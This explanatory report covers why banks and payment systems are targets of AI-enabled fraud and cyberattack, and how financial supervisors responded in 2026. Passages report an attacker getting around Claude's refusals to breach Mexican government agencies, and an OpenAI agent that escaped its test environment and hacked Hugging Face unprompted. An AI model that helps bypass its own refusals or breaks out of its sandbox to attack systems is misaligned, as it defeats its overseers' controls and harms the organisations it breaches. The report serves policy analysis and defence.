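# Banks and payment systems in AI security: why they are targeted by AI-enabled fraud and cyberattack, and why they help coordinate the response

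## How money moves, where it can be attacked, and who supervises it

Banks hold money that a thief can move in seconds. Many of them share the same software, and public authorities examine them more closely than almost any other business. Banks and payment systems therefore come up often in AI security, the study of how people can misuse or attack artificial intelligence (AI) and how to prevent the harm. Criminals can use AI to write scam messages, imitate voices and search software for flaws, and at a bank they can use these abilities to steal money directly. Governments already have staff who know the banks' systems, and they have the legal power to demand changes.

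### The path of a payment

Suppose a customer owes a builder £4,000 and pays from a phone app. The customer's bank checks that the login is genuine and the balance is sufficient, then deducts the money from the account. The builder uses a different bank, so the customer's bank must both tell that bank about the payment and transfer the money to it.

In a payment system, an operator sets the rules and runs the network, or hires firms to run it, according to the Bank of England's guide to its own systems, *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. The banks then pay each other through accounts they all hold at the central bank. In this last step, called settlement, the central bank lowers one bank's balance and raises another's.

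Most everyday transfers settle in bulk. If customers of Bank A send £90 million to customers of Bank B during a cycle, and £80 million goes the other way, Bank A pays only the £10 million difference. The operator does this calculation across all the banks, so each one ends the cycle owing or receiving a single amount. In Britain, banks normally settle after their customers' accounts have changed, so the builder may well have spent the £4,000 before the two banks settle. To limit the risk from a bank failing before it settles, the operator can cap what each bank may owe at the cash that bank has set aside in advance.

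CHAPS, the British system for high-value transfers such as house purchases and deals between financial firms, settles each payment individually, immediately and irrevocably. It carries about 0.5% of UK payments by number and 92% by value. In 2024 it handled more than £344 billion on an average working day. About 35 institutions connect to CHAPS directly, and several thousand others pay through one of them. A bank that makes payments for another bank in this way is called a correspondent bank, and an international payment may pass through several.

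An attacker can interfere at any point on this path, but the simplest target is the payer. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, perhaps by posing as the builder and supplying new account details. The bank's checks all pass because the real customer is giving the order on their own phone. AI helps with the deception. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, warned of phishing messages tailored to each recipient and of deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of real people.

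A more skilled attacker bypasses the customer and breaks into the sending bank's systems. Whoever controls the computer staff use to prepare payments can issue orders in the bank's name, for far larger sums than any customer could send.

Attacks further along, on the operator and its suppliers, are more likely to aim at disruption. An operator is a financial market infrastructure, meaning a shared body through which many institutions settle what they owe. If its systems stop, payments stop for everyone who uses it, and a failure at some suppliers would have the same effect. According to the Bank of England's *RTGS and CHAPS service description*, CHAPS instructions reach the settlement accounts over the network of SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages for banks around the world. This kind of reliance on an outside firm is called a third-party dependency. The G7 group pointed out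 that AI companies are becoming such suppliers, and that an incident at a widely used one could affect many banks at once.

The thief still has to move the money out of the receiving account before the bank can freeze it. Criminals therefore pass it quickly through accounts belonging to money mules, people who receive and forward stolen funds, sometimes without knowing they are stolen. The money is then withdrawn as cash, converted to cryptocurrency or sent to another country. The receiving bank has the last good chance to stop it, often with only a few hours to act.

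### Software flaws and AI models

Attackers usually break into a bank or an operator by using a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. The system stays exposed from the time the flaw is discovered until the patch is installed, and banks cannot always install a patch at once, because a faulty one can itself take a service down. The worst case for a defender is a zero-day vulnerability, which has no patch because the software's developer does not know about it.

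The number of severe software vulnerabilities published each day has risen. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted those with a severity score of nine or more out of ten in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for research and cooperation. The count rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They suspect that AI tools account for part of the latest jump, but the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for vulnerabilities.

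A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may lose that status within months. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners, was a frontier model that could find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and combine several in one attack. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using tools, with little human direction. An agent attacking a network might scan it, read the results, try an exploit, read the error message and try something else. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI is unusually well suited to this work because every step produces text or code that a model can read and immediately shows whether the step succeeded. Defenders can have agents do the same on their own systems.

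### The Bangladesh Bank theft

None of this technology existed in February 2016, when hackers stole from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The bank kept its dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that serves foreign central banks. According to the complaint Bangladesh Bank (2019) filed in a New York court, the break-in began with emails from a supposed job applicant, containing a résumé link that installed malicious software. The hackers then explored the bank's network for most of a year before they reached the computers that handled SWIFT messages. They struck on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when the Bangladeshi weekend was starting and New York was at work. The receiving bank in the Philippines would be shut the following Monday for the Chinese New Year.

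The Reuters reporters Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft that summer, counted 35 false payment orders. The New York Fed at first rejected them all because they did not name the correspondent banks that the money should pass through. The hackers added the missing details and resent the orders the same day. Bangladesh Bank counted 36 original orders, of which one was complete and 34 of the others were resent. By either count, the New York Fed received 35 usable orders and paid five of them.

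The orders totaled about $951 million, according to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), which charged three men as members of a North Korean military intelligence agency. A court has yet to test these charges. The five orders that were paid sent $81 million to the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka, so about $850 million never left the account.

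Luck played a large part in that. Much of the money was bound for the Jupiter branch of a Philippine bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). A tanker and a shipping firm covered by US sanctions on Iran were also called Jupiter, so the name came up when New York Fed staff screened payments for sanctions, and they looked harder at the whole batch. One person familiar with the matter told Das and Spicer that it was a "total fluke". The four orders paid to the Philippines also contained the word Jupiter, but they were properly formatted and authenticated, and had gone through automatically before anyone reviewed them. Months later, it was still unclear why the other thirty had not also gone through automatically, and a member of Congress was planning to ask the New York Fed.

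The $20 million came back because the hackers misspelled "foundation" in the name of the Sri Lankan recipient. Accounts differ on who noticed. Fortune (2016) reported in the first weeks that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, had queried it. Bangladesh Bank's complaint, which is later and more detailed, says that staff at the receiving bank, Pan Asia Banking Corporation, noticed the error and also thought the sum unusually large. Both banks may have queried the payment.

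The remaining $81 million went through to four RCBC accounts. These had been opened nine months earlier under fictitious names, with $500 in each, and had not been used since. According to the complaint, an RCBC operations manager noticed the odd transfers on the Friday and the bank put a hold on the accounts, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. Most of the money was gone by the following Tuesday, much of it into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. Bangladesh Bank has since recovered about $15 million from the Philippines, according to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026), which leaves a loss of roughly $66 million. The police in Dhaka had still not filed their report ten years after the theft.

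Afterwards the two central banks blamed each other. The New York Fed said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions. That was true, but authentication shows only that a message came from the right terminal with the right credentials, not that anyone at Bangladesh Bank meant to send it. The orders were also unusual. Over the previous eight months Bangladesh Bank had sent fewer than two a working day, none of them to an individual, and now dozens arrived in a few hours, mostly payable to individuals. However, the New York Fed generally looked for unusual patterns the day after payment. When its staff sent questions to Dhaka, nobody there saw them because the hackers had disabled the printer for incoming messages. Bangladesh Bank staff discovered the theft on Saturday and wrote to an email address that the New York Fed read only on weekdays.

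The financial system caught about nine-tenths of the attempted theft, mostly through checks that had other purposes. Attackers today might not make the same errors, because a language model is unlikely to misspell "foundation" and could easily learn what a complete payment order looks like. But software that compares each order with the customer's past behaviour before payment would have had plenty of evidence to work with in this case. The G7 group lists detecting new fraud patterns among AI's uses for defenders.

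### Who is responsible for what

The New York Fed was acting here as a banker, holding an account and paying out of it. Central banks also provide the accounts banks use to settle payments with each other, and some operate a payment system themselves, as the Bank of England has done with CHAPS since 2017. Most also watch over the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England's standard is that critical payments finish by the end of the day they are due, even when something has gone wrong. Officials call the ability to meet such a standard operational resilience, which means keeping critical services running, or restoring them quickly, when systems fail or come under attack.

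Supervisors deal with firms one at a time. They read a bank's internal reports, question its managers, and can require it to change its practices. In Britain the main bank supervisor is part of the central bank; in the United States several agencies share the work. Cyber security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, know more about attackers and software flaws and issue warnings to every industry, but they usually cannot order a bank to do anything. A cyber security agency may therefore warn a bank about a dangerous flaw in its software, while the bank's supervisor holds it responsible for dealing with the flaw.

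The international bodies are harder to tell apart. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) provides banking services to central banks, publishes research and hosts committees, including the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In that committee, supervisors agree common standards for banks, including principles on operational resilience from 2021. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 crisis, looks for weaknesses across the world's financial system and has published advice for firms on responding to cyber incidents. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the European Union's financial system as a whole. It can issue public warnings and recommendations, and authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not.

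None of these international bodies can fine a bank. Their standards take effect when a national authority or the European Union turns them into binding rules, which firms can face penalties for breaking. One such rule is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has been in force for financial firms since January 2025 and requires banks to report major technology incidents to their authorities. Supervisory guidance describes good practice, but a bank may do things another way if it can defend the choice. US banking agencies wrote into their regulations in 2021 that guidance does not have the force of law. Banks tend to follow it anyway, because the supervisors who wrote it also examine them. Some official texts are not even guidance. The G7 Cyber Expert Group wrote that its statement on AI "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

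### Five views of what AI changes

The most serious view is that frontier AI threatens the whole financial system. Those who hold it, including several of the official bodies that issued warnings in 2026, are concerned about systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one or several firms disrupts financial services across the economy. If many banks run the same software, a single flaw found by an AI model provides a way into all of them.

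Others accept that attacks are getting faster but think the existing cyber rules are enough, as long as firms also apply them faster. Attackers were already using stolen passwords and unpatched software to break in before AI, and the remedies are well known.

Others think both sides are focusing on the wrong problem, because fraud against customers does more harm. It happens every day, and a criminal can commit it with a convincing voice on the telephone, without breaking into a bank.

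Some people think finance should help coordinate the response to AI risk because financial authorities already meet, share warnings and run exercises together. They often favour controlled access, where an AI company releases a powerful model only to vetted organisations, usually for defence, so that banks and their suppliers can fix their systems before criminals have the same tool.

The last view concerns the AI that banks use themselves. For years supervisors have made banks test the mathematical models behind their lending and trading. This is meant to limit model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Some people think this testing is a good basis for governing AI in general, but it was developed around credit scores and may not work for a system that writes its own plans and acts on them.

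## The view that frontier AI threatens the whole financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has made the fullest case that frontier AI endangers more than individual banks. Its General Board adopted the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June 2026 and made it public on 7 July. A longer ESRB report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), gives the detailed reasoning. The ESRB sees the new models as "a structural increase in systemic cyber risk" and thinks nobody yet has a fully effective way to contain it. Because this was a warning and not a recommendation, national authorities have no duty to respond.

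In June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They wrote it for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but gave their own views, and they worry mainly about how many firms an attacker could hit at once. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), raised the subject in a letter dated 28 August to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors.

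The phrase "most immediate concern" appears in a paragraph about frontier AI in the FSB's press release (2026), so Bailey probably meant that cyberattack is the most urgent of the problems AI raises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, took Bailey's letter to rank AI-driven attacks above every other threat to financial stability. But the press release also covers Bailey's worries about borrowing in the share and bond markets, high valuations and private credit, and does not rank them against AI. Bailey was also more cautious than the ESRB, warning in the letter that frontier AI "may have the ability materially to alter" cyber risk (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

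### How a software flaw could become a financial crisis

The ESRB first argues that AI could make banks face more serious software flaws at once. Skilled specialists used to need a long time to find a serious vulnerability in widely used software, so banks had to deal with only a few at a time. AI models can now do much of the searching. Adrian and colleagues give two examples from Anthropic's own testing of Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a set of video tools, that more than a million automated test runs had missed.

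The ESRB expects other models to catch up soon. Developers had trained the first ones to write good code, and the ability to find weaknesses was a by-product, so a model trained to find them might do better. The ESRB had thin evidence for all this when it wrote. It relied on developers' announcements and on tests in which models took over a simulated company network, and it acknowledged in a footnote that there were few data on the models' real-world performance.

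By convention, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the developer privately and usually allows 90 days for a patch before publishing, so that the flaw can be fixed before attackers exploit it. Even after publication, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn the description of a flaw into an exploit that worked against a particular organisation, so a bank that took two weeks to test and install a patch was usually safe. The ESRB believes attackers using frontier models now need only minutes or hours, and describes this as a collapse of the "time buffers" that defenders rely on.

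Patches make the problem worse, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the change, and AI models can do this quickly. Once a patch is released, organisations are at risk until they install it. The ESRB thinks some banks will be unable to do so in time, because testing and installing a patch in a critical system may take longer than an attacker needs to work backwards from the patch to the flaw.

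Banks also take a risk if they install every patch the moment it arrives, because a patch they haven't tested is more likely to crash their systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. No attacker was involved, but the ESRB cites an estimate that the crash cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

When a bank has too many security flaws to fix at once, its staff usually rank them by how severe they are, how likely an attacker is to use them and what an attack would do to the affected system. They fix the worst immediately and leave the rest for later. This works as long as only a few flaws are urgent. Each assessment takes time, so a flood of critical flaws could overwhelm the staff who rank them, and even with a perfect ranking, a bank would still have to find a way to repair fifty critical systems in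 a week. AI also makes it riskier to postpone minor repairs, since a model may be able to combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

Banks face a similar choice when they suspect an intruder. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and AI is not the only reason attackers are getting faster. A security team can hardly investigate an alarm in 29 minutes. Software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines would be fast enough, but a false alarm could then shut down a payment service.

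The trouble described so far affects one bank. The ESRB says financial stability has depended on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping", and it sees two ways they could start to overlap. Cheap, automated attacks might become so frequent that several banks are dealing with one at any given time. Or a single flaw might expose many banks at once, because they use the same operating systems, cloud companies and open-source components (software that anyone may use for free, often maintained by volunteers).

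Adrian and colleagues base their case mainly on this second possibility. They expect AI to let attackers find a weakness in widely used software and exploit it at many firms within a short period, rather than to bring new kinds of attack. A shared weakness makes simultaneous outages more likely. Suppose that each of ten banks has a 1% chance of an outage in any given week. If the outages are unrelated, three or more banks will be down in the same week about once in 9,000 weeks. If every outage comes from a flaw in software that all ten share, all ten will be down together about once in 100 weeks, even though each bank's own risk is still 1%. Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows exactly where.

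Part of the difficulty is that authorities cannot see all the connections. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB notes that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components inside their products, and that some firms are exempt. Banks also cannot repair software that belongs to someone else. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported in December that authorities were facing calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers.

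A shared operator such as a payment system is harder to replace than a single bank, so the ESRB regards financial market infrastructures as particularly vulnerable.

The last step is a loss of confidence. Repeated outages, even short ones, might persuade people that their money is unsafe and lead them to move it to another bank or country. A bank that loses enough deposits is in trouble even if the attackers stole nothing.

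Corrupted records could do more damage than an outage, because customers can wait for service to return, but a bank with an unreliable ledger cannot tell them how much money they have. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, the British government's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and doubts about account balances could set off mass withdrawals. In his letter, Bailey asks firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

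This step has less evidence than the others. Adrian and colleagues mention two disruptions: a technical fault at the Bank of England in 2023 and a February 2025 outage of TARGET, which euro area banks use to settle payments. Both show that a technical problem at a central operator can reach core markets, but neither caused a bank run. These cases don't show what would happen if outages were longer, repeated, or known to be the work of an enemy.

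### What an attack costs

The ESRB also argues that AI reduces the "price of admission" for attackers. Someone who could never have hired a team of skilled hackers may be able to pay for a model. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or code, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate in their BIS bulletin that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens.

That figure equals the allowance the UK AI Security Institute gave models for each attempt at its simulated network, where even the best models succeeded only some of the time. It is safest to treat the figure as the cost of an attempt, which may fail. An attempt is worth making, on average, if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds that cost. The last column of this table illustrates that rule with an assumed 1% chance of success and does not come from the bulletin.

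| Model | Cost of one attempt, mid-2026 | Gain needed to break even at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | $500,000–$1 million |
| Other frontier models, such as GPT-5.5 | about $1,000–$2,000 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| The cheapest models, such as DeepSeek | $50–$100 | $5,000–$10,000 |

At a 1% chance of success, a $10,000 attempt pays only if the gain exceeds $1 million, while a $100 attempt pays if it exceeds $10,000. But cheaper models also succeed less often, so using the same 1% for all of them is misleading. If only one in 10,000 of the $100 attempts succeeds, the attacker again needs a gain of more than $1 million. Aldasoro and colleagues give no success rates for the cheapest models, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent saving is real.

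The calculation also leaves out most of a criminal's other costs. A thief has to get the money out through mules or casinos, pay everyone involved and avoid arrest. The profit is what remains after that, which was at most $81 million in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

Even so, stealing $81 million would justify a $10,000 attempt with a chance of success as low as one in 8,100, so the price of the model hardly matters for a target of that size. Attackers were held back by a shortage of people with the skill and patience to spend most of a year inside a bank's network, and AI may ease that shortage at any of these prices. Price matters more for small targets. A 1% chance of stealing $50,000 from a small lender would easily justify spending $100 on an attempt, but not $10,000. If cheap models become good enough, sophisticated attacks will become worthwhile against many firms that were once too small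 to target.

Small firms are also the least able to pay for protection. The ESRB notes that security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one. It worries that the weakest firm in a connected system may affect the rest.

Aldasoro and colleagues describe a more general imbalance, in which a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. If an attacker makes 100 separate attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With the cheapest models, the 100 attempts would cost no more than $10,000 in total. The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may well not be, because a model that cannot get past a certain defence will probably fail in the same way each time.

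Defenders have some advantages that this comparison leaves out. They pay the same price for tokens as attackers, and a software company can inspect code that outsiders may never see. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in Firefox, a web browser, rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A single patch can also protect every bank that runs the same flawed software, provided that the bank installs it in time.

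However, firms have less incentive to look for flaws than they should. A bank that searches open-source code pays the whole cost, while every other user of the code benefits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will probably search too little, and they favour coordinated searches.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB's report includes three imagined scenarios, in order of severity, to help authorities discuss how the harm might spread. It presents them "without any implied likelihood".

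In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs obtain frontier models and attack small banks, cryptocurrency firms and other lightly defended companies. Most of the banks suffer only minor losses, but one fails and the authorities have to step in. Several cryptocurrency firms lose so much data that some go bankrupt. The wider damage comes from the reaction, as customers of small banks move their savings to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them.

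In the next scenario, which is about espionage, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have hidden access to most of the EU's large banks and financial authorities. Some banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss them as noise, and payments continue as normal. Over the following years, European firms lose business to foreign competitors who seem to know their plans in advance.

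In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and prepares to attack the systems that carry out payments and settle trades. Intelligence agencies know the state has the model but expect it to attack the defence industry, energy and water. Fearing discovery, the attackers strike early while spreading false information to frighten the public. They also leak the model, and criminals and activists join in. The system operators' backup arrangements are inadequate, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

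Only this last scenario ends in the kind of collapse that the most alarming summaries of the ESRB's work suggest. The financial system keeps working in the espionage scenario, and the attacks themselves stay local in the first scenario. The collapse also requires a lot to go wrong at once, including a mistaken intelligence assessment and failed backups at several operators.

All three scenarios assume that European institutions cannot get comparable models for their own defence. This was realistic when the ESRB wrote, because Anthropic had just withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls. But it builds in an advantage for attackers, so the scenarios cannot show whether attackers would still have one if both sides had the same tools.

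### If defenders gain more in the long run

The ESRB itself expects AI to help defenders more than attackers over a longer period, "as has been the case with previous technological shifts". It does not name those shifts, but the idea is plausible. A software company can use a model to find and remove flaws in its code before selling it, so over time attackers should have fewer to find. The ESRB's warning says that the benefits will probably arrive gradually "over the next few years", and that attackers will have the advantage until then.

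The case for alarm therefore seems to depend on that interim period. One way to check this is to suppose that the ESRB is wrong and defenders have had the advantage from the start.

If software companies find most flaws before attackers do and banks install the patches promptly, attackers will have fewer ways in than before, however fast their tools are. That would remove much of the fear of successful break-ins and make the most severe scenario much less plausible.

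Patching would remain a problem no matter who finds the flaws. If defenders discover thousands of them, banks still have to test and install thousands of patches, and attackers can still use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. A rushed patch can also take down a payment system without any attack. These problems should pass if the old flaws eventually run out. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pace of patching will fall or stay high, since newer models may keep finding flaws that older ones missed.

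The danger from shared software would also remain. In the example of the ten banks, suppose that better defence halves each bank's risk of an outage to 0.5% a week, but that every outage now comes from a flaw they all share. All ten would go down together about once in 200 weeks, which is still far worse for the system than unrelated outages at twice the rate.

However, banks were sharing software long before 2026, and the ESRB was already writing about systemic cyber risk in 2020. Anyone who claims that AI has increased the danger therefore has to show that it makes simultaneous failures more likely. The best reason to think so is that adapting an attack to each new target used to take human labour, which limited how many firms a group could attack in a week. A newer reason is reliance on a few AI companies, because an ordinary fault at one of them would be enough to cause simultaneous failures,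 even without an attacker.

Even if attackers are not ahead of defenders, the ESRB's case still implies that banks probably face several years of urgent repairs, with more outages and some chance that many firms will have one at the same time. The claim that attackers could bring down the financial system depends on their being ahead, and so far there is little direct evidence that they have the "decisive" short- to medium-term advantage that the ESRB describes. The Record reported on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

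This is weak evidence against the ESRB's warning, which had been published less than two months earlier. The companies with the strongest models had not released them to the public, and successful spies keep their break-ins secret. Bailey's letter also cited a July incident in which an AI agent belonging to OpenAI escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No criminal was behind the attack and Hugging Face is not a bank, but the incident showed that a model could break into a real company's systems without anyone telling it to.

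The ESRB is less clear about what happens after the interim period. Its warning calls the next few years "transitional" but also raises the possibility of a "permanent increase in systemic cyber risk". Both could be true if each new generation of models restarts the race between attackers and defenders, or if some banks depend on old systems that they can never properly secure. The ESRB does not develop either scenario, and without one of them "structural" seems too strong a word for a danger it expects defenders to overcome.

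Adrian and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because their main advice does not depend on who is ahead. They want banks to divide up their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and to practise restoring their systems after an attack. These measures would be worthwhile however long attackers keep their advantage, and would also help with accidental outages. Security staff already know most of them, and Adrian and colleagues think many existing protections remain useful if banks strengthen them and apply them more widely. They do not rule out that finance will eventually need to rebuild its defences more fundamentally.

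## The view that existing cyber rules suffice if firms act faster

Many supervisors think banks should carry out their current defensive work much faster under existing rules, and see no need for a separate set of cyber rules for AI. The fullest statement of this position is *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, September 2026), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors put international standards into practice. The paper accepts that frontier AI is a step change in cyber risk and that break-ins will become more likely, but argues that attackers still mostly use methods that banks know how to stop.

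Their main example comes from outside banking. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. Two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did much of the technical work. Claude sometimes refused, but the attacker found ways around the refusals. With this help, one person could study unfamiliar systems and tailor attacks to them in hours instead of days or weeks. Yet many of the openings were ordinary weaknesses that the agencies could have fixed by installing patches, changing passwords and dividing up their networks.

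Crisanto and colleagues make an exception for AI agents that banks run themselves. They want banks to list these agents, log what they do, limit the tools and data they can reach, require human approval for high-impact actions and have a reliable way to stop them. They treat these as additions to the existing rules. They also acknowledge that MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that security staff use to classify attacks, covers the individual steps of an attack but not an agent that plans and runs the whole sequence.

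### How attackers got in before Mythos

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the best evidence on how attackers get in, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. In 31% of those breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen credentials, such as passwords, accounted for 13%.

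That 13% is down from 22%, but Security Point Break's *Verizon 2026 DBIR biggest security shifts* (2026) attributes part of the fall to a change of method. Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, and it accounted for 6% of breaches. If all of those would previously have counted as stolen credentials, the comparable figure is 19%, a fall of only three percentage points.

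Crisanto and colleagues cite security experts who say that weak authentication and known, unpatched vulnerabilities are still the leading causes of breaches. Verizon's figures support this, but the two together were the way in for fewer than half of breaches (44%), and the 31% that began with exploited vulnerabilities includes zero-days, which nobody could have patched. But stolen credentials played some part in 39% of breaches, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026), because attackers who get in another way often use them later.

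In finance and insurance, the methods of entry were more evenly split. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 22% of 1,300 breaches, phishing in 20% and stolen credentials in 15%. A bank that installed every patch on the day it came out would still have been open to most of these attacks.

Verizon also found that criminals mainly used AI to do familiar things. When they used it to write malicious software, the typical technique already appeared in 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a rare technique. Verizon's advice to defenders was "Refinement, not revolution". However, its data end in late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they do not cover attacks that use models of that class.

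Verizon's figures on repairs are more worrying. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix. At these rates, a company with 100 flaws one year and 150 the next would have fixed 38 in the first year and 39 in the second. The share it fixed would have fallen because its workload grew while its capacity stayed about the same.

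According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers blamed this backlog more than AI for the rise in exploited vulnerabilities. That helps the case for existing rules, since the remedy is well known but organisations are not applying it. But the case also depends heavily on firms acting faster. They were getting slower before the strongest models arrived, and letters from supervisors do not give banks more engineers to speed up the work.

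Banks also rely on suppliers for some of the work. American Banker reports that last year attackers stole the data of about 824,000 customers of 80 American banks and credit unions through an unpatched firewall at Marquis Software Solutions, a marketing and compliance supplier.

### What authorities asked of banks in 2026

Supervisors began writing to banks within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in April. In Australia, the bank supervisor APRA (2026) wrote to firms on 30 April, and the markets regulator ASIC (2026) followed on 8 May. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and markets, issued a joint statement on 15 May.

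The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent banks a circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), on 2 June. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. Its letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), is the most demanding of the six.

| Authority | What it asked for | Legal weight |
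|---|---|---|
| OSFI | Faster patching, and restricted access to systems that have to wait for a patch | Good practice that firms may apply at their discretion |
| APRA | Timely patching, wider security testing and controls over AI agents | Existing requirements, with a threat of enforcement |
| ASIC | A return to cyber security basics, with the letter put before the board | Existing expectations |
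| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Faster repairs on a large scale, including of flaws that suppliers find | Existing expectations |
| HKMA | A review of defences that assumes faster attacks, and better-protected backups | Existing requirements |
| ECB | A detailed action plan by 31 October | Based on binding EU law |

The advice to banks hardly varies: they should know what software they run, patch it quickly, limit what an intruder can reach and practise recovering. Crisanto and colleagues compared 11 jurisdictions and found that, as of September, authorities were generally strengthening existing rules rather than creating separate ones for AI. Agreement among supervisors is weaker evidence that these rules suffice than a fall in successful attacks would be. The same authorities also commented on the paper before it was published.

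The bigger difference is in how the regulators follow up. The British statement says in a footnote that it introduces no new expectations. OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin*, the introduction to its series of notices, goes further and says that these "are not regulatory expectations" at all. The ECB, by contrast, will discuss each plan with the bank that wrote it, monitor progress and compare the plans with one another. It wrote to 110 institutions, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman expects national authorities to make similar demands of the smaller banks they supervise, according to its *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

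The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This is sensible because it leaves banks more time for patching, which is often done by the same staff who answer the supervisor's questions about it.

APRA had the most direct evidence about firms' practices. In late 2025 it examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, and found that their patching timetables did not consistently match the faster threat. Software written with AI was arriving so quickly that it strained the checks firms make before changing their systems. APRA also criticised firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology", which is slightly at odds with the idea that nothing fundamental has changed. It proposed no additional requirements for now, but said it would consider whether any were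 needed.

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations. Participants agreed that AI tools for defence were no substitute for the basics, according to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). They also wanted boards to settle certain questions before a crisis, such as who has authority to shut down a system. A bank that first debates this during an attack will probably decide too late.

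Hong Kong has put more weight on recovery. The HKMA is developing a framework for testing how banks respond once an attacker is inside, and planned a first trial for late 2026. A statutory code of practice, which took effect on the day of the HKMA's circular, explains how banks designated as critical infrastructure can meet their duties under Hong Kong's computer security law. These duties are binding, but they apply to cyber risk in general and were not written for frontier AI.

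### How the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act works

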